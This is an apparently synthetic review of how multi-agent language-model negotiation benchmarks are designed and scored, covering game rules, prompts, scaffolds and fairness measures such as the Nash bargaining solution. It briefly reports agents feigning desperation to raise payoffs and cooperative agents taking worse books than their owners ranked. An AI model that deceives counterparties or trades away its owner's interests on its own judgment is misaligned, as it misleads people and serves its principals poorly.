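# Multi-agent negotiation and game benchmarks: varying the number of agents, their capability and the degree of competition

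## What these benchmarks vary, and why capability is hard to isolate

In a multi-agent negotiation benchmark, two or more language models bargain with each other under fixed rules, and a program scores the deal they reach. A language model by itself only produces text, so researchers turn it into an *agent*, a program that can act, by giving it a role, a goal, a format for making and accepting offers, and a record of what the other players have said. They then run the negotiation many times, varying the models, the number of players or the goals, and compare the results.

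*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) sets up a simple sale on a platform called NegotiationArena. One agent sells an object that cost it 40 units of a made-up currency to produce. The other agent has 100 units and values the object at 60. Neither knows the other's figure. The seller names a price, the two exchange messages and counteroffers for up to ten rounds, and the game ends when one of them accepts. At a price of 50, each side gains 10. At 41, the seller gains 1 and the buyer gains 19. Any price between 40 and 60 yields the same total gain of 20, while failing to agree yields zero. This total gain is called the *surplus*, the value an agreement creates beyond what the parties would have without it.

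A *game* fully describes such a situation by specifying who the players are, what each knows, which moves each can make, and what each receives at every possible ending (its *payoff*). An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. In the standard example, the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $100 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A second player who cares only about money does better by accepting any positive amount, so the first player offers $1 and keeps $99. Bianchi and colleagues ran a longer version with counteroffers, and the models moving first ended up with about $50 to $71 on average. The one-round equilibrium does not strictly apply to a game with counteroffers, but the gap is large enough to show why researchers use equilibria as reference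 points and not as forecasts of how language models will play.

Most of the games in these benchmarks are *mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The buyer and the seller both prefer a deal at 50 to no deal, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a shared pizza. If Alice and Bob are both hungry, every slice Alice gets is a slice Bob loses. If both like cheese, they agree on how much to put on. If Alice is much hungrier and Bob cares more about a thick crust, Bob can give up slices in return for the crust he wants, and both benefit. An agent that fights over every slice may beat its opponent but miss that trade.

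In *self-play*, every player in the game is the same model, while in *cross-play*, different models play together. A *sweep* is a set of runs in which the researcher changes chosen settings step by step and holds the rest fixed. A *confound* is something that changes along with the setting under study and could explain the result instead. For example, if a researcher replaces a weak model with a strong one and rewrites the instructions at the same time, the new instructions are a confound.

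### Why people want to know

Researchers are mainly interested in three settings: the number of agents, the capability of the models behind them, and the degree of competition, meaning how far one agent's gain requires another's loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues vary all three in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. The interest is partly practical. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents at scale to negotiate binding contracts with their suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

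People will not all have equally good agents, and the best evidence that this matters comes from a market with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and let an agent buy and sell belongings for them. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. Every agent in two of them used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Across the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are not small, since the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

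The people who got the worse deals did not seem to notice. Participants rated the deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both parties.

This was a pilot with volunteers from a single company, but Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the price differences reflect the choice of model. They do not show that the stronger model made the market as a whole better off, because a higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Extra deals could add value to the market, but some of these may have gone to Opus users instead of Haiku users.

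Whether stronger agents enlarge the total or only take more of it matters politically. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) argues that public debate has focused on how much value AI will add and has given far less attention to who gets it. Michelle Vaccaro, who studies negotiation at Harvard Business School, says good agents could give professional bargaining skill to people who never had the time to learn it or the money to hire someone, but could widen the gap if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Her remarks appear in 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story on Anthropic's search for norms that bargaining agents should follow.

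Funders of safety research worry more broadly that agents that are safe individually may behave badly as a group. In its call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, Schmidt Sciences names the lack of realistic and reproducible test environments as a bottleneck and asks for models that predict how a population's properties change with its size, mix of agents and individual agents' capabilities. In April 2026, a Princeton thesis with the same title as Zhang and colleagues' paper *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) described systematic evidence on capability gaps as still missing.

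### The same two models, two different gaps

That evidence is hard to produce because a negotiation score depends on the game as well as the model.

Suppose a deal needs every agent's consent, and the agents are considering a fair offer. Each agent independently accepts with probability 0.95 if it runs on the weaker model and 0.99 if it runs on the stronger one. In self-play with *N* agents, the chance of a deal is then 0.95^*N* for the weaker model and 0.99^*N* for the stronger.

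| Agents | Deal rate, weaker model | Deal rate, stronger model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% | 8 |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 18 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 31 |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 54 |
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 36 |

Two laboratories could test this same pair of models, one with two agents and the other with ten, and publish gaps of 8 and 31 points (calculated from unrounded figures). The gaps would differ because the unanimity rule compounds a small difference between individual agents, though a reader would naturally conclude that the second laboratory had found a much bigger difference in capability. The gap grows up to about 40 agents, then narrows as both deal rates approach zero.

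Changing the rule can remove the gap. If only six of ten agents must accept, both models reach a deal more than 99.9% of the time, so a researcher who looked only at deal rates would report that capability makes no difference.

The result also depends on how many of the weaker agents the researcher replaces with the stronger model. If the researcher replaces only one, the deal rate rises from 90% to 94% in a group of two and from 60% to 62% in a group of ten. So with the same two acceptance probabilities, the benefit of the stronger model grows with group size when it replaces every agent and shrinks when it replaces only one.

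In this toy case, taking the tenth root of the 60% deal rate recovers the model's own figure of 0.95. No such simple correction works for real negotiations. An agent that has just read nine acceptances may be more inclined to accept, so the decisions are not independent. A larger group also means a longer conversation to keep track of and more interests to satisfy.

### Ability, tendency and the limits of the game

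A low score can mean that the model could not do better, that it could have but did something else, or that no player could have done better in that game. These explanations call for different responses, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

The distinction between ability and tendency is standard in this field. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, another call for proposals, separates *capabilities*, what a system can do, from *propensities*, what it tends to do. A second Anthropic experiment, in which employees' agents traded books, shows why a benchmark needs both concepts. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough did slightly better for their owners, while some of the more cooperative agents deliberately took books lower on their owners' lists so that everyone would get one. A benchmark that counted only each agent's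 own payoff would rate those cooperative agents as weaker negotiators.

Instructions can shift these tendencies even when the model stays the same. Bianchi and colleagues found that an agent pretending to be desperate could raise its payoff by 20% against a standard GPT-4 opponent. The effect of instructions does not carry over reliably from one setting to another. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an MIT competition that ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents with different instructions. PYMNTS reports that warm agents consistently outperformed ruthless ones in that competition. A benchmark that uses one fixed set of instructions therefore cannot separate a model's ability from its response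 to that wording.

Even when agents fail because they lack an ability, one still has to work out which ability is missing. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested whether agents that bargain over several issues use what they learn about the other side. The agents often worked out their partner's preferences early and accurately, but then failed to organise their concessions around them. A template that made the proposed exchanges explicit did not make them more effective. That is some reason to think the agents lacked a skill, since if they had merely been disinclined to trade concessions, a prompt that spelled out the trades should have helped. But someone who saw only the final deals could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the models did not understand their partners.

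The rules of the game also limit what agents can score. In the buyer and seller game, no pair of agents, however capable, can create more than 20 units of surplus. In Davidson and colleagues' simplest game, two agents divide a fixed amount. In self-play, where a model negotiates with a copy of itself, one copy's gain is the other's loss, so the average payoff per agreement is exactly half for every model and can't be used to compare their skill.

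Turn order and role also affect the results. In one NegotiationArena game, the agents swap resources, and the agent that moves second tends to win. GPT-4 won 76% of the games that had a winner when it moved second against Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when they switched places. Either order alone would suggest a clear winner, but averaging the two puts GPT-4 ahead by only 52% to 48%. In the price game, GPT-4 was easily the best buyer, paying about 41 on average, but all the models got similar prices as sellers. In the consumer-market negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), however, the choice of model for the seller affected the outcome much more than the choice for the buyer.

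### The first benchmarks

Much later work follows the pattern of two 2024 studies, one by Davidson and colleagues and the other by Bianchi and colleagues. Both used two agents in every game. Davidson and colleagues varied the model, the number of issues (one or two), whether the agents' interests on each issue were opposed or aligned, and whether the agents cared about the issues to different degrees. They limited negotiations to ten rounds and gave a payoff of zero if any issue was left unsettled. Each model played both sides and both starting positions, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel any advantage these gave. Bianchi and colleagues varied the game (resource swaps, a multi-round ultimatum game, and the sale described above), the model and the order of play, and ran 60 negotiations for each ordered pair of models. Other benchmarks had more than two agents, such as the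 scorable games that Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced in 2023, which *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) includes in its survey of the field.

The two 2024 studies disagree about which model negotiates best. Bianchi and colleagues rank GPT-4 first overall and report that GPT-3.5 did worst at swapping resources. In Davidson and colleagues' cross-play, the older and weaker GPT-3.5 led in almost every category. With one issue and opposed interests, it earned 0.34 of the available payoff against GPT-4's 0.27. That gap is larger than the standard error of either figure but could still be due to chance. Scoring probably accounts for some of the disagreement, because Davidson and colleagues counted every failure to reach a deal as zero. When GPT-4 played itself on a single issue where both sides wanted the same thing, it got 99% of the possible payoff in games that ended in a deal, but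 only 58% of games did. Misread instructions also affected Bianchi and colleagues' results. In a fifth of its price negotiations, GPT-3.5 stated its goal as selling for exactly 40, the production cost, which would leave it no profit.

Models have since improved a great deal. In Davidson and colleagues' self-play games, agreement rates ranged from 5% to 88% depending on the model and the game. In the two-party supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students on cases from an MBA negotiation course. When nearly every two-agent game ends in a deal, researchers can no longer use the deal rate to tell strong models apart, and have to look at how much value the deal creates and who gets it.

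## Writing the rules, the scenarios and the prompts

A game needs more than a single price to settle if it is to show both how much value a deal creates and who gets it. Suppose two agents have to divide three items, A, B and C. Agent 1 values them at 6, 3 and 1 points, and agent 2 values them at 1, 3 and 6. Each item goes whole to one agent, and both agents get zero if they fail to agree. Of the eight possible divisions, the two with the highest combined score give A to agent 1 and C to agent 2, which leaves only B to compete for. Neither agent knows the other's values, so they have to discover this by talking. Item allocation is also one of the three games in Zhang and colleagues' sweeps.

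### The parts of a game

Even a game this small requires several design decisions, and each can create a performance gap between models that has little to do with how well they negotiate.

In the example, both lists of values add up to 10 and each mirrors the other, so neither *seat* (a player's position in the game, with its role, turn and private values) is worth more. If agent 2's values were 2, 6 and 12, a model that always played agent 2 would tend to collect more points without negotiating any better. Games with many issues also test arithmetic. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six agents bargained over five issues. Depending on the prompt, 19% to 27% of GPT-3.5's proposals were worth less to the proposing agent than its own minimum, compared with fewer than 4% of GPT-4's. The paper attributes these proposals to faulty calculation,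 which lowers a model's score however well it bargains.

An *outside option* is what an agent receives if it walks away. If it is worth zero, almost any division of the three items is better than no deal. If each agent can get 5 points elsewhere, only two divisions leave both better off: agent 1 takes A alone, or A and B. If each can get 7, no division does. The best total of 15 is still more than the 14 they get without a deal, but the items can't be split to make both better off. Both agents should then walk away, and a benchmark that counted deals would rank a model that accepts every offer above one that correctly refuses. Weak models do accept bad deals. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the lowest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the flagships.

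The effect of speaking order depends on the model and on what the researcher measures. In the camera market of *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), final prices were generally highest when the seller opened at $550, lower when the seller opened at $520, and lowest when the buyer made the first offer. In the meeting-scheduling games of *CalBench* (2026), first speakers revealed more private information (4.71 against 3.78 on the benchmark's scale), but their scheduling costs were no higher. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) found that moving first or second changed most models' win rates by less than about five points, with several exceptions. By contrast, when *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) paired different models to solve mazes, the results depended heavily on which model opened the conversation. Because the effect differs between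 models, subtracting a standard correction can't replace switching the order between runs.

A limit on rounds can lower the scores of models that negotiate more thoroughly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, flagship models took 3.25 rounds on average and captured 98.9% of the available surplus, while the lowest tier took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. A limit of three rounds would probably have cut off more of the flagships' negotiations than the lowest tier's.

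Time limits can do more damage. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1's chat version negotiated a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, they reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time. With a limit of four to six minutes, which they were told only at the start, they reached one 4% of the time. Adding the time remaining to each message raised that to 32%. The offers were about equally good in both timed versions, but agents without the countdown accepted far fewer of them. A test that used only time limits would therefore have made the model look unable to bargain.

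An acceptance rule has to specify how many agents must agree and what counts as agreeing. Sehgal and colleagues had each agent fill in a yes-or-no field for acceptance next to its message and its offer, so the program did not have to infer acceptance from the prose. A program can also accept on an agent's behalf whenever an offer clears the agent's minimum. This prevents serious mistakes, but it also stops the benchmark from testing a skill it may be meant to measure.

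Researchers must also decide how much of the conversation each agent sees. Abdelnabi and colleagues show the last six messages, which is roughly one per player in a six-player game. If a researcher kept that window and raised the number of players to ten, each agent would not see the latest position of at least three others, and a fall in the deal rate could come from the window instead of the group size. Showing the whole conversation, however, favours models that handle long texts well. The choice between words and numbers also affects models differently. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, restricting agents to numerical offers raised the buyer's share from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini but shifted results towards the seller for the two stronger Gemini models.

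Finally, agents have to write in a format that a program can read. Two teams that reproduced the six-party game found this to be a serious obstacle for small models. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, could not extract a deal from 60% of the games that Qwen 2.5 1.5B played. In some, the model marked its answer with asterisks instead of the expected tag. When a model left out the tags separating its private notes from its public message, the game's original code showed the notes to every player. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, traced most of the leaks in their own runs to this fault. Llama-3-8B exposed private text 69% of the time and GPT-4o never did, a gap that a reader could easily mistake for a difference in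 how well the models keep secrets.

### Generating and checking scenarios

A benchmark needs many versions of its game, because one set of numbers may happen to suit one model. A program can draw the private values at random from a *seed*, a number that makes the draw repeatable, so that every model faces the same games. It then calculates what each agent would get from every possible deal and discards any game in which no deal gives every agent more than its outside option, such as the three-item example with outside options of 7. It can also select games by how strongly the agents' interests conflict.

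Ten agents can divide twenty items in 10^20 ways, too many to list. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) therefore combines small games, which a program can solve exactly, with larger ones and with games built from climate negotiation documents. In the larger games, it measures how much a method improves on not negotiating. The variety mattered because one method did best in balanced games, another where negative effects dominated and a third where positive effects dominated.

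Researchers also rename the parties and issues so that a model cannot recall a good answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted their main game from HarborCo, a classroom exercise that models could have met in training. When they had GPT-4 rename everything and left the scores alone, GPT-4's success rate went from 81% to 86%, so it does not seem to have relied on recalling the names. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues made the same comparison with three other models. GPT-4o mini stayed at 55%, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 85% to 95%, and Mistral-Small fell from 80% to 60%. Each figure comes from 20 games, so all of these changes could be due to chance. A model could still recognise the structure of a renamed game, so changing the numbers guards against recall better than renaming does.

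New stories are harder to produce. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model write three more scenarios, then checked them by hand and assigned the scores themselves. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues noticed that all the games involved construction projects, as did ten more that they generated with the same prompt. After they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, the model generated scenarios about a military budget and planning a conference.

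### The scorable games and two reproductions

In Abdelnabi and colleagues' main game, a company wants to build a sports complex and negotiates with five other parties, including an environmental group, a labour union and neighbouring cities. They negotiate over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options, up to a total of 100, and a minimum score it will accept. A deal passes if at least five parties reach their minimums, including the company and the party that funds the project. The agents take 24 turns in total, and then the company proposes the final deal.

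Researchers can make the game harder by raising the minimums without changing the story. GPT-4 succeeded in 81% of games when 55 deals were acceptable, 65% when 30 were, and 30% when only 17 were. This drop of 51 percentage points is almost as large as the 61-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the standard game.

Newer models have nearly solved the standard game. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues measured success rates of 95% and 90% for two models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model. These models satisfied all six parties in only 55% and 65% of games, compared with 33% for GPT-4. Even this stricter measure needs a baseline, because a simple script with no language model satisfied all six parties in 47% of games. In the script, each party in turn improves randomly chosen issues until it reaches its minimum.

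Success in the standard game is also a poor predictor of success in the other games. The rates below are the percentage of games in which at least five parties, including both veto holders, got an acceptable deal. The GPT-4 figures come from Abdelnabi and colleagues, and the rest come from Carrasco Pollo and colleagues.

| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
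| Standard | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| New game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| New game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| New game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 |

Mistral-Small beats GPT-4o mini by 25 points in the standard game and loses to it by 55 in the third new game. All four games have about the same number of acceptable deals, so matching that number did not make the games equally difficult for every model.

García and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether the game measures negotiation at all. They had the company's agent propose a final deal without talking to anyone. GPT-4o mini succeeded 90% of the time after a single round of reasoning and 80% after six, compared with 80% in the full negotiation. The company can guess a reasonable compromise from the shared description, which mentions other cities that want compensation and an Environmental League worried about dolphins and sea lions. The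 other parties don't vote, because the program accepts for them. García and colleagues conclude that the game mainly tests how well a model infers a compromise from the description and follows the format.

Their samples were small, with ten games per model in the full version, and one of the original experiments suggests that conversation does have some effect. When Abdelnabi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 to the parties that stood to benefit from the project and kept GPT-4 for everyone else, success fell from 81% to 62%. Those parties could influence the outcome only through what they said. When only the company used GPT-3.5, success fell further, to 50%. In this game, the effect of a stronger model depends a great deal on whether it plays the company.

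### How prompts change the comparison

A *scaffold* is everything added to a model so that it can play, including its prompts, memory and tools. Abdelnabi and colleagues prompt each agent to score the earlier proposals, infer what the others want, generate candidate deals, choose one, and plan ahead. With all these steps, GPT-4 succeeded in 15% of games and GPT-3.5 in 20%. Without the steps for scoring earlier proposals and generating candidates, GPT-4 succeeded in 81%. The reported gap of 81% to 20% compares each model under its own best prompt, and it disappears when both use the full prompt. The remaining models were tested with the prompt that suited GPT-4, which may have understated what they could do.

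Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these steps on GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B. On the main measure, Qwen2.5-72B won under all 16 prompts, by 20 to 85 points, so those results do not show the reversal that they warn a change of prompt could cause. The choice of measure affected the ranking more. Across all 16 prompts, GPT-4o mini satisfied all six parties in 27 of 320 games and Qwen2.5-72B in only 5.

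The same instruction about attitude can raise one model's success rate and lower another's. When one party that wanted tighter limits on the project was told to be greedy, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 57%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 55% to 80%.

One number in the prompt can also affect the outcome more than the choice of model does. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents learn from their prompts how much each side loses from delay. The experiment varied this setting along with the agents' capability, the buyer's type and who made the first offer. The delay setting accounted for 90% of the variation that these four factors produced in how the agents split the surplus.

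A scaffold can also determine whether larger models do better. *The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested models of different sizes in *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a game in which agents cook together. It compared scaffolds that spelled out how to collaborate with ones that did not. With clear instructions, performance rose with model size in both self-play and cross-play. Without them, the models struggled to work out how to collaborate, and the relationship between size and performance no longer held. A researcher who tested only one of these scaffolds could have missed that the effect of size depended on the instructions.

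A bare prompt may be fairer than detailed instructions if agents will meet strangers without shared instructions, because it is closer to what the benchmark should measure. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* argues that independently built agents are unlikely to share detailed, specialised scaffolds, and that these scaffolds tend to suit one narrow task. In its experiments, frontier models given simple, general scaffolds still failed to coordinate in minimal games.

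*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) reports the largest scaffold effect. Five agents, one of them a public authority, negotiate rules on financial trading or emergency electricity cuts for up to 15 turns. On each turn an agent supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counteroffer or leaves. The authority decides whatever remains unsettled. Andric compared a plain prompt, the same prompt with the model's built-in reasoning switched on, and a prompt that had each agent keep a private notebook with five headings, such as its own concessions and the issues still open. The table shows how many games out of 45 ended in agreement.

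| Model | Plain prompt | Built-in reasoning | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | no such mode | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A sweep over these four models would show no effect of capability if the agents had no notebook. When they have one, the newer GPT-5.2 reaches fewer agreements than GPT-4.1. The agents had to keep their own record of the negotiation. Allowing longer answers did not help, nor did general-purpose notes, free private thinking or a ready-made summary of who had softened their position.

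Andric mainly asks whether models can stand in for people in simulations. He separates a *solver*, which looks for the best move, from a *sampler*, which should reproduce the range of what people plausibly do, including late concessions and poor deals. Built-in reasoning is meant to improve solving, and it did not make the games end more realistically. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counteroffer on every turn of every game. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek with reasoning softened its position in 93% of games, which looked much more human, but it never settled. The notebook did not produce a good sampler either, because it made nearly every Gemini game end in compromise.

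These games have no scores, so holding out for the authority's decision was not necessarily a mistake. Andric responds to this objection by testing scripted agents. Agents that conceded as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 games, while agents that never conceded did not reach agreement in any. This shows that agreement was possible under the rules, but not that anyone would have been better off agreeing.

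### What to freeze, randomise and vary

When comparing models, the researcher should keep the prompt wording, round limit, acceptance rule, message window and the program that reads the answers the same. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* holds prompts, tools and computing budgets constant across 260 configurations and changes only the model and the way the agents coordinate. The limits should be loose enough for the slowest model to finish, and the program should accept answers with small formatting errors and count unreadable ones separately. Andric's program treats an unreadable turn as opposition, so he recounted every such turn as a concession to check that parsing errors had not caused his result.

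Models accessed over the internet are harder to keep fixed. When Sehgal and colleagues returned to their experiment several months later, they could not reproduce their earlier results for one model because its original host no longer offered it. They dropped that model and reran the baseline for the others alongside each new test.

A benchmark should randomize private values, names, seats and speaking order, but use the same seeds for every model. In the three-item game, each model would play both lists of values and move first in half of its games with each list. The games would also use many sets of numbers besides 6, 3 and 1.

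The remaining step is to vary the model and at least one feature of the scaffold. Running every model with both a bare prompt and one that explains how to trade would show whether the models' ranking depends on the instructions. If the stronger model leads only with the second prompt, the researcher should attribute the lead to the combination of model and prompt.

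## Scoring outcomes so that different games can be compared

Raw payoffs depend on the units and the size of the game. In the three-item game, agent 1 values items A, B and C at 6, 3 and 1, so a payoff of 9 is nearly the most it can get. The same payoff is less than half of the 20 units of surplus available in the NegotiationArena sale. If a researcher multiplied every price in the sale by 100, the payoff gap between two models would also grow a hundredfold, although neither had changed its behaviour.

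One remedy is to rescale each agent's payoff. In the car-purchase negotiations of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, which cover ten terms from price to colour, the formula is

rescaled payoff = (payoff − walk-away value) / (best possible payoff − walk-away value)

so that 0 is the agent's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal. A payoff of 9 in the three-item game becomes 0.9. But two agents can rarely both have their ideal deal. They can average at most 0.75 in the three-item game and 0.5 if they both want the same items, so a low rescaled payoff may still reflect the game and not the players. The remaining scores compare the result with what the game allowed.

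### How much value the agents create

The deal rate is the number of agreements divided by the number of games. It only makes sense if the researcher separates games in which a mutually beneficial deal exists from games in which none does. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models bargain over a price with a simulated buyer or seller. In a third of the games, no price could suit both sides, and the benchmark counted any agreement in those games as an error.

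*Joint efficiency* is the total value achieved divided by the largest total achievable:

joint efficiency = sum of the agents' payoffs / largest possible sum

If the agents have outside options, the value of those options is subtracted from both sums. In the three-item game, the best total is 15. If agent 1 gets A and B and agent 2 gets C, their payoffs are 9 and 6, so the deal is 100% efficient. If agent 1 gets A and C and agent 2 gets B, their payoffs are 7 and 3, which total 10, so efficiency is 67%.

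Now suppose both agents value the items at 6, 3 and 1. Every division that hands out all three items totals 10, because each item is worth the same to both agents. Joint efficiency is 100% for every such deal and 0% for no deal. A skilled negotiator and one that accepts the first offer get the same joint efficiency, so a sweep over this game would show no effect of capability on value creation, even if the effect is large in other games. The compatibility ratio, defined in the next section, helps identify such games in advance.

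Adding payoffs also assumes that a point is worth the same to both agents. If agent 2's values were 10, 30 and 60, its preferences between the items would stay about the same, but giving it every item would now produce the largest total. Benchmarks often avoid this by giving every agent the same maximum score, which treats the agents as equally important.

Two ways of averaging efficiency over many games can give different scores. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) adds up the gains from all sales and divides by the total gains available. Suppose an agent closes a sale worth 100 and misses one worth 10. It scores 91% by this method, but 50% if the researcher calculates a percentage for each sale and averages the two. The first method suits a firm that cares about money, while the second gives more weight to small, difficult deals.

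### Who gets the value

An agent's *share of surplus* is its gain over its outside option, divided by the sum of all agents' gains. If a deal gives two agents 9 and 6 points and both have outside options worth 0, agent 1's share is 60%. If both outside options were worth 5 points, the same deal would give them gains of 4 and 1, and agent 1's share would be 80%.

For a single price, Deng and colleagues measure how far the deal is from the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value:

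price bias = (price − midpoint) / (buyer's value − seller's cost)

In the NegotiationArena sale, the midpoint is 50, so a price of 41 has a bias of −0.45. This is close to the limit of −0.5, where the buyer gets the entire surplus.

The ranking of agents can depend on whether scores include failed negotiations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's gain by the surplus available in each game and count failures as zero. An agent's average score therefore equals its deal rate multiplied by its average share in games that ended in a deal. GLM-5.1 took 72.1% of the surplus when it reached a deal, compared with 69.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.1 failed more often, so Claude led by 69.4% to 68.6% when failures were included. The margins of error overlap, so neither lead is certain.

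Scores are even harder to compare when agents can choose which negotiations to finish. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where models run an online business and bargain with suppliers, abandoned sessions do not count toward any of the three negotiation scores. An agent that took 80% of the surplus in its four easiest bargains and abandoned the other six would outscore one that finished all ten and took 60%. The benchmark therefore reports the number of abandoned sessions alongside the scores.

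A share also doesn't reflect the size of the total. Agent 1 gets 70% of the surplus at 7 and 3 and 60% at 9 and 6, so the first outcome looks more exploitative, but both agents are worse off than in the second. To detect this loss, the researcher needs to compare the outcome with what the agents could have had.

### The Nash bargaining solution and the exploitation index

The most common reference is the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the deal that maximises the product of the agents' gains:

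(agent 1's payoff − its outside option) × (agent 2's payoff − its outside option)

In the three-item game the outside options are zero, and once A goes to agent 1 and C to agent 2, only B is left to divide. If agent 1 gets a fraction *s* of B, the product of the two payoffs is (6 + 3*s*) × (9 − 3*s*). This is largest when *s* is one half, which gives each agent 7.5 and a product of 56.25. If the items can't be split, tossing a coin for B gives the same payoffs on average.

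Unlike joint efficiency, the solution does not depend on the units used for each agent's values. Multiplying all of agent 2's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal still has the highest product.

An *exploitation index* measures how far an agent's payoff exceeds its share under a stated fairness reference. A simple version is

exploitation index = (actual gain − gain at the reference) / gain at the reference

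If agent 1 scores 9 and agent 2 scores 6, agent 1 is 1.5 points above 7.5, so its index is +20%. The table shows scores for five deals, assuming the agents can split items. The distance column shows each deal's straight-line distance from the Nash bargaining solution, with each agent's payoff rescaled to a range of 0 to 1.

| Deal | Payoffs | Joint efficiency | Agent 1's share | Agent 1's index | Distance | Gini |
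|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to agent 1, C to agent 2, B halved | 7.5 and 7.5 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B to agent 1 | 9 and 6 | 100% | 60% | +20% | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| A and C to agent 1 | 7 and 3 | 67% | 70% | −7% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Every item halved | 5 and 5 | 67% | 50% | −33% | 0.35 | 0 |
| Everything to agent 1 | 10 and 0 | 67% | 100% | +33% | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The last three deals are equally inefficient, for different reasons. The agents miss the trade of A for C when they halve every item, even though that split looks fair. They also miss it at 7 and 3, where agent 1 gets the larger share but still ends up below its fair payoff. When agent 1 takes everything, any change that helps agent 2 hurts agent 1. Economists call such a deal *Pareto efficient*, even though its total is far from the best.

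A deal's distance from the Nash bargaining solution reflects both waste and unfairness, so it helps to report its distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal as well. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports both distances. When the researchers gave both agents a summary of each other's preferences, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053, while the distance from the Nash bargaining solution fell only from 0.240 to 0.228. The agents wasted less, but their deals still favoured the buyer. These averages cover only completed deals, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 5% to 13%, so part of the improvement could come from excluding more of the hardest cases.

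Another option is to divide the product that the agents achieve by the largest possible one. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) does this after averaging each product over many games. The deal at 9 and 6 scores 96% and the one at 7 and 3 scores 37%. However, if two agents each end up 2 points below their outside options, the product of −2 and −2 is +4, which looks like a gain. The paper catches this by separately checking that every agent gets at least its outside option.

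When items must stay whole, one agent has to get B, so even the fairest deal leaves one agent at +20% on the index and the other at −20%. A score of +20% in a single game is therefore no evidence of exploitation. It is better evidence if a model still averages well above zero after playing both seats many times.

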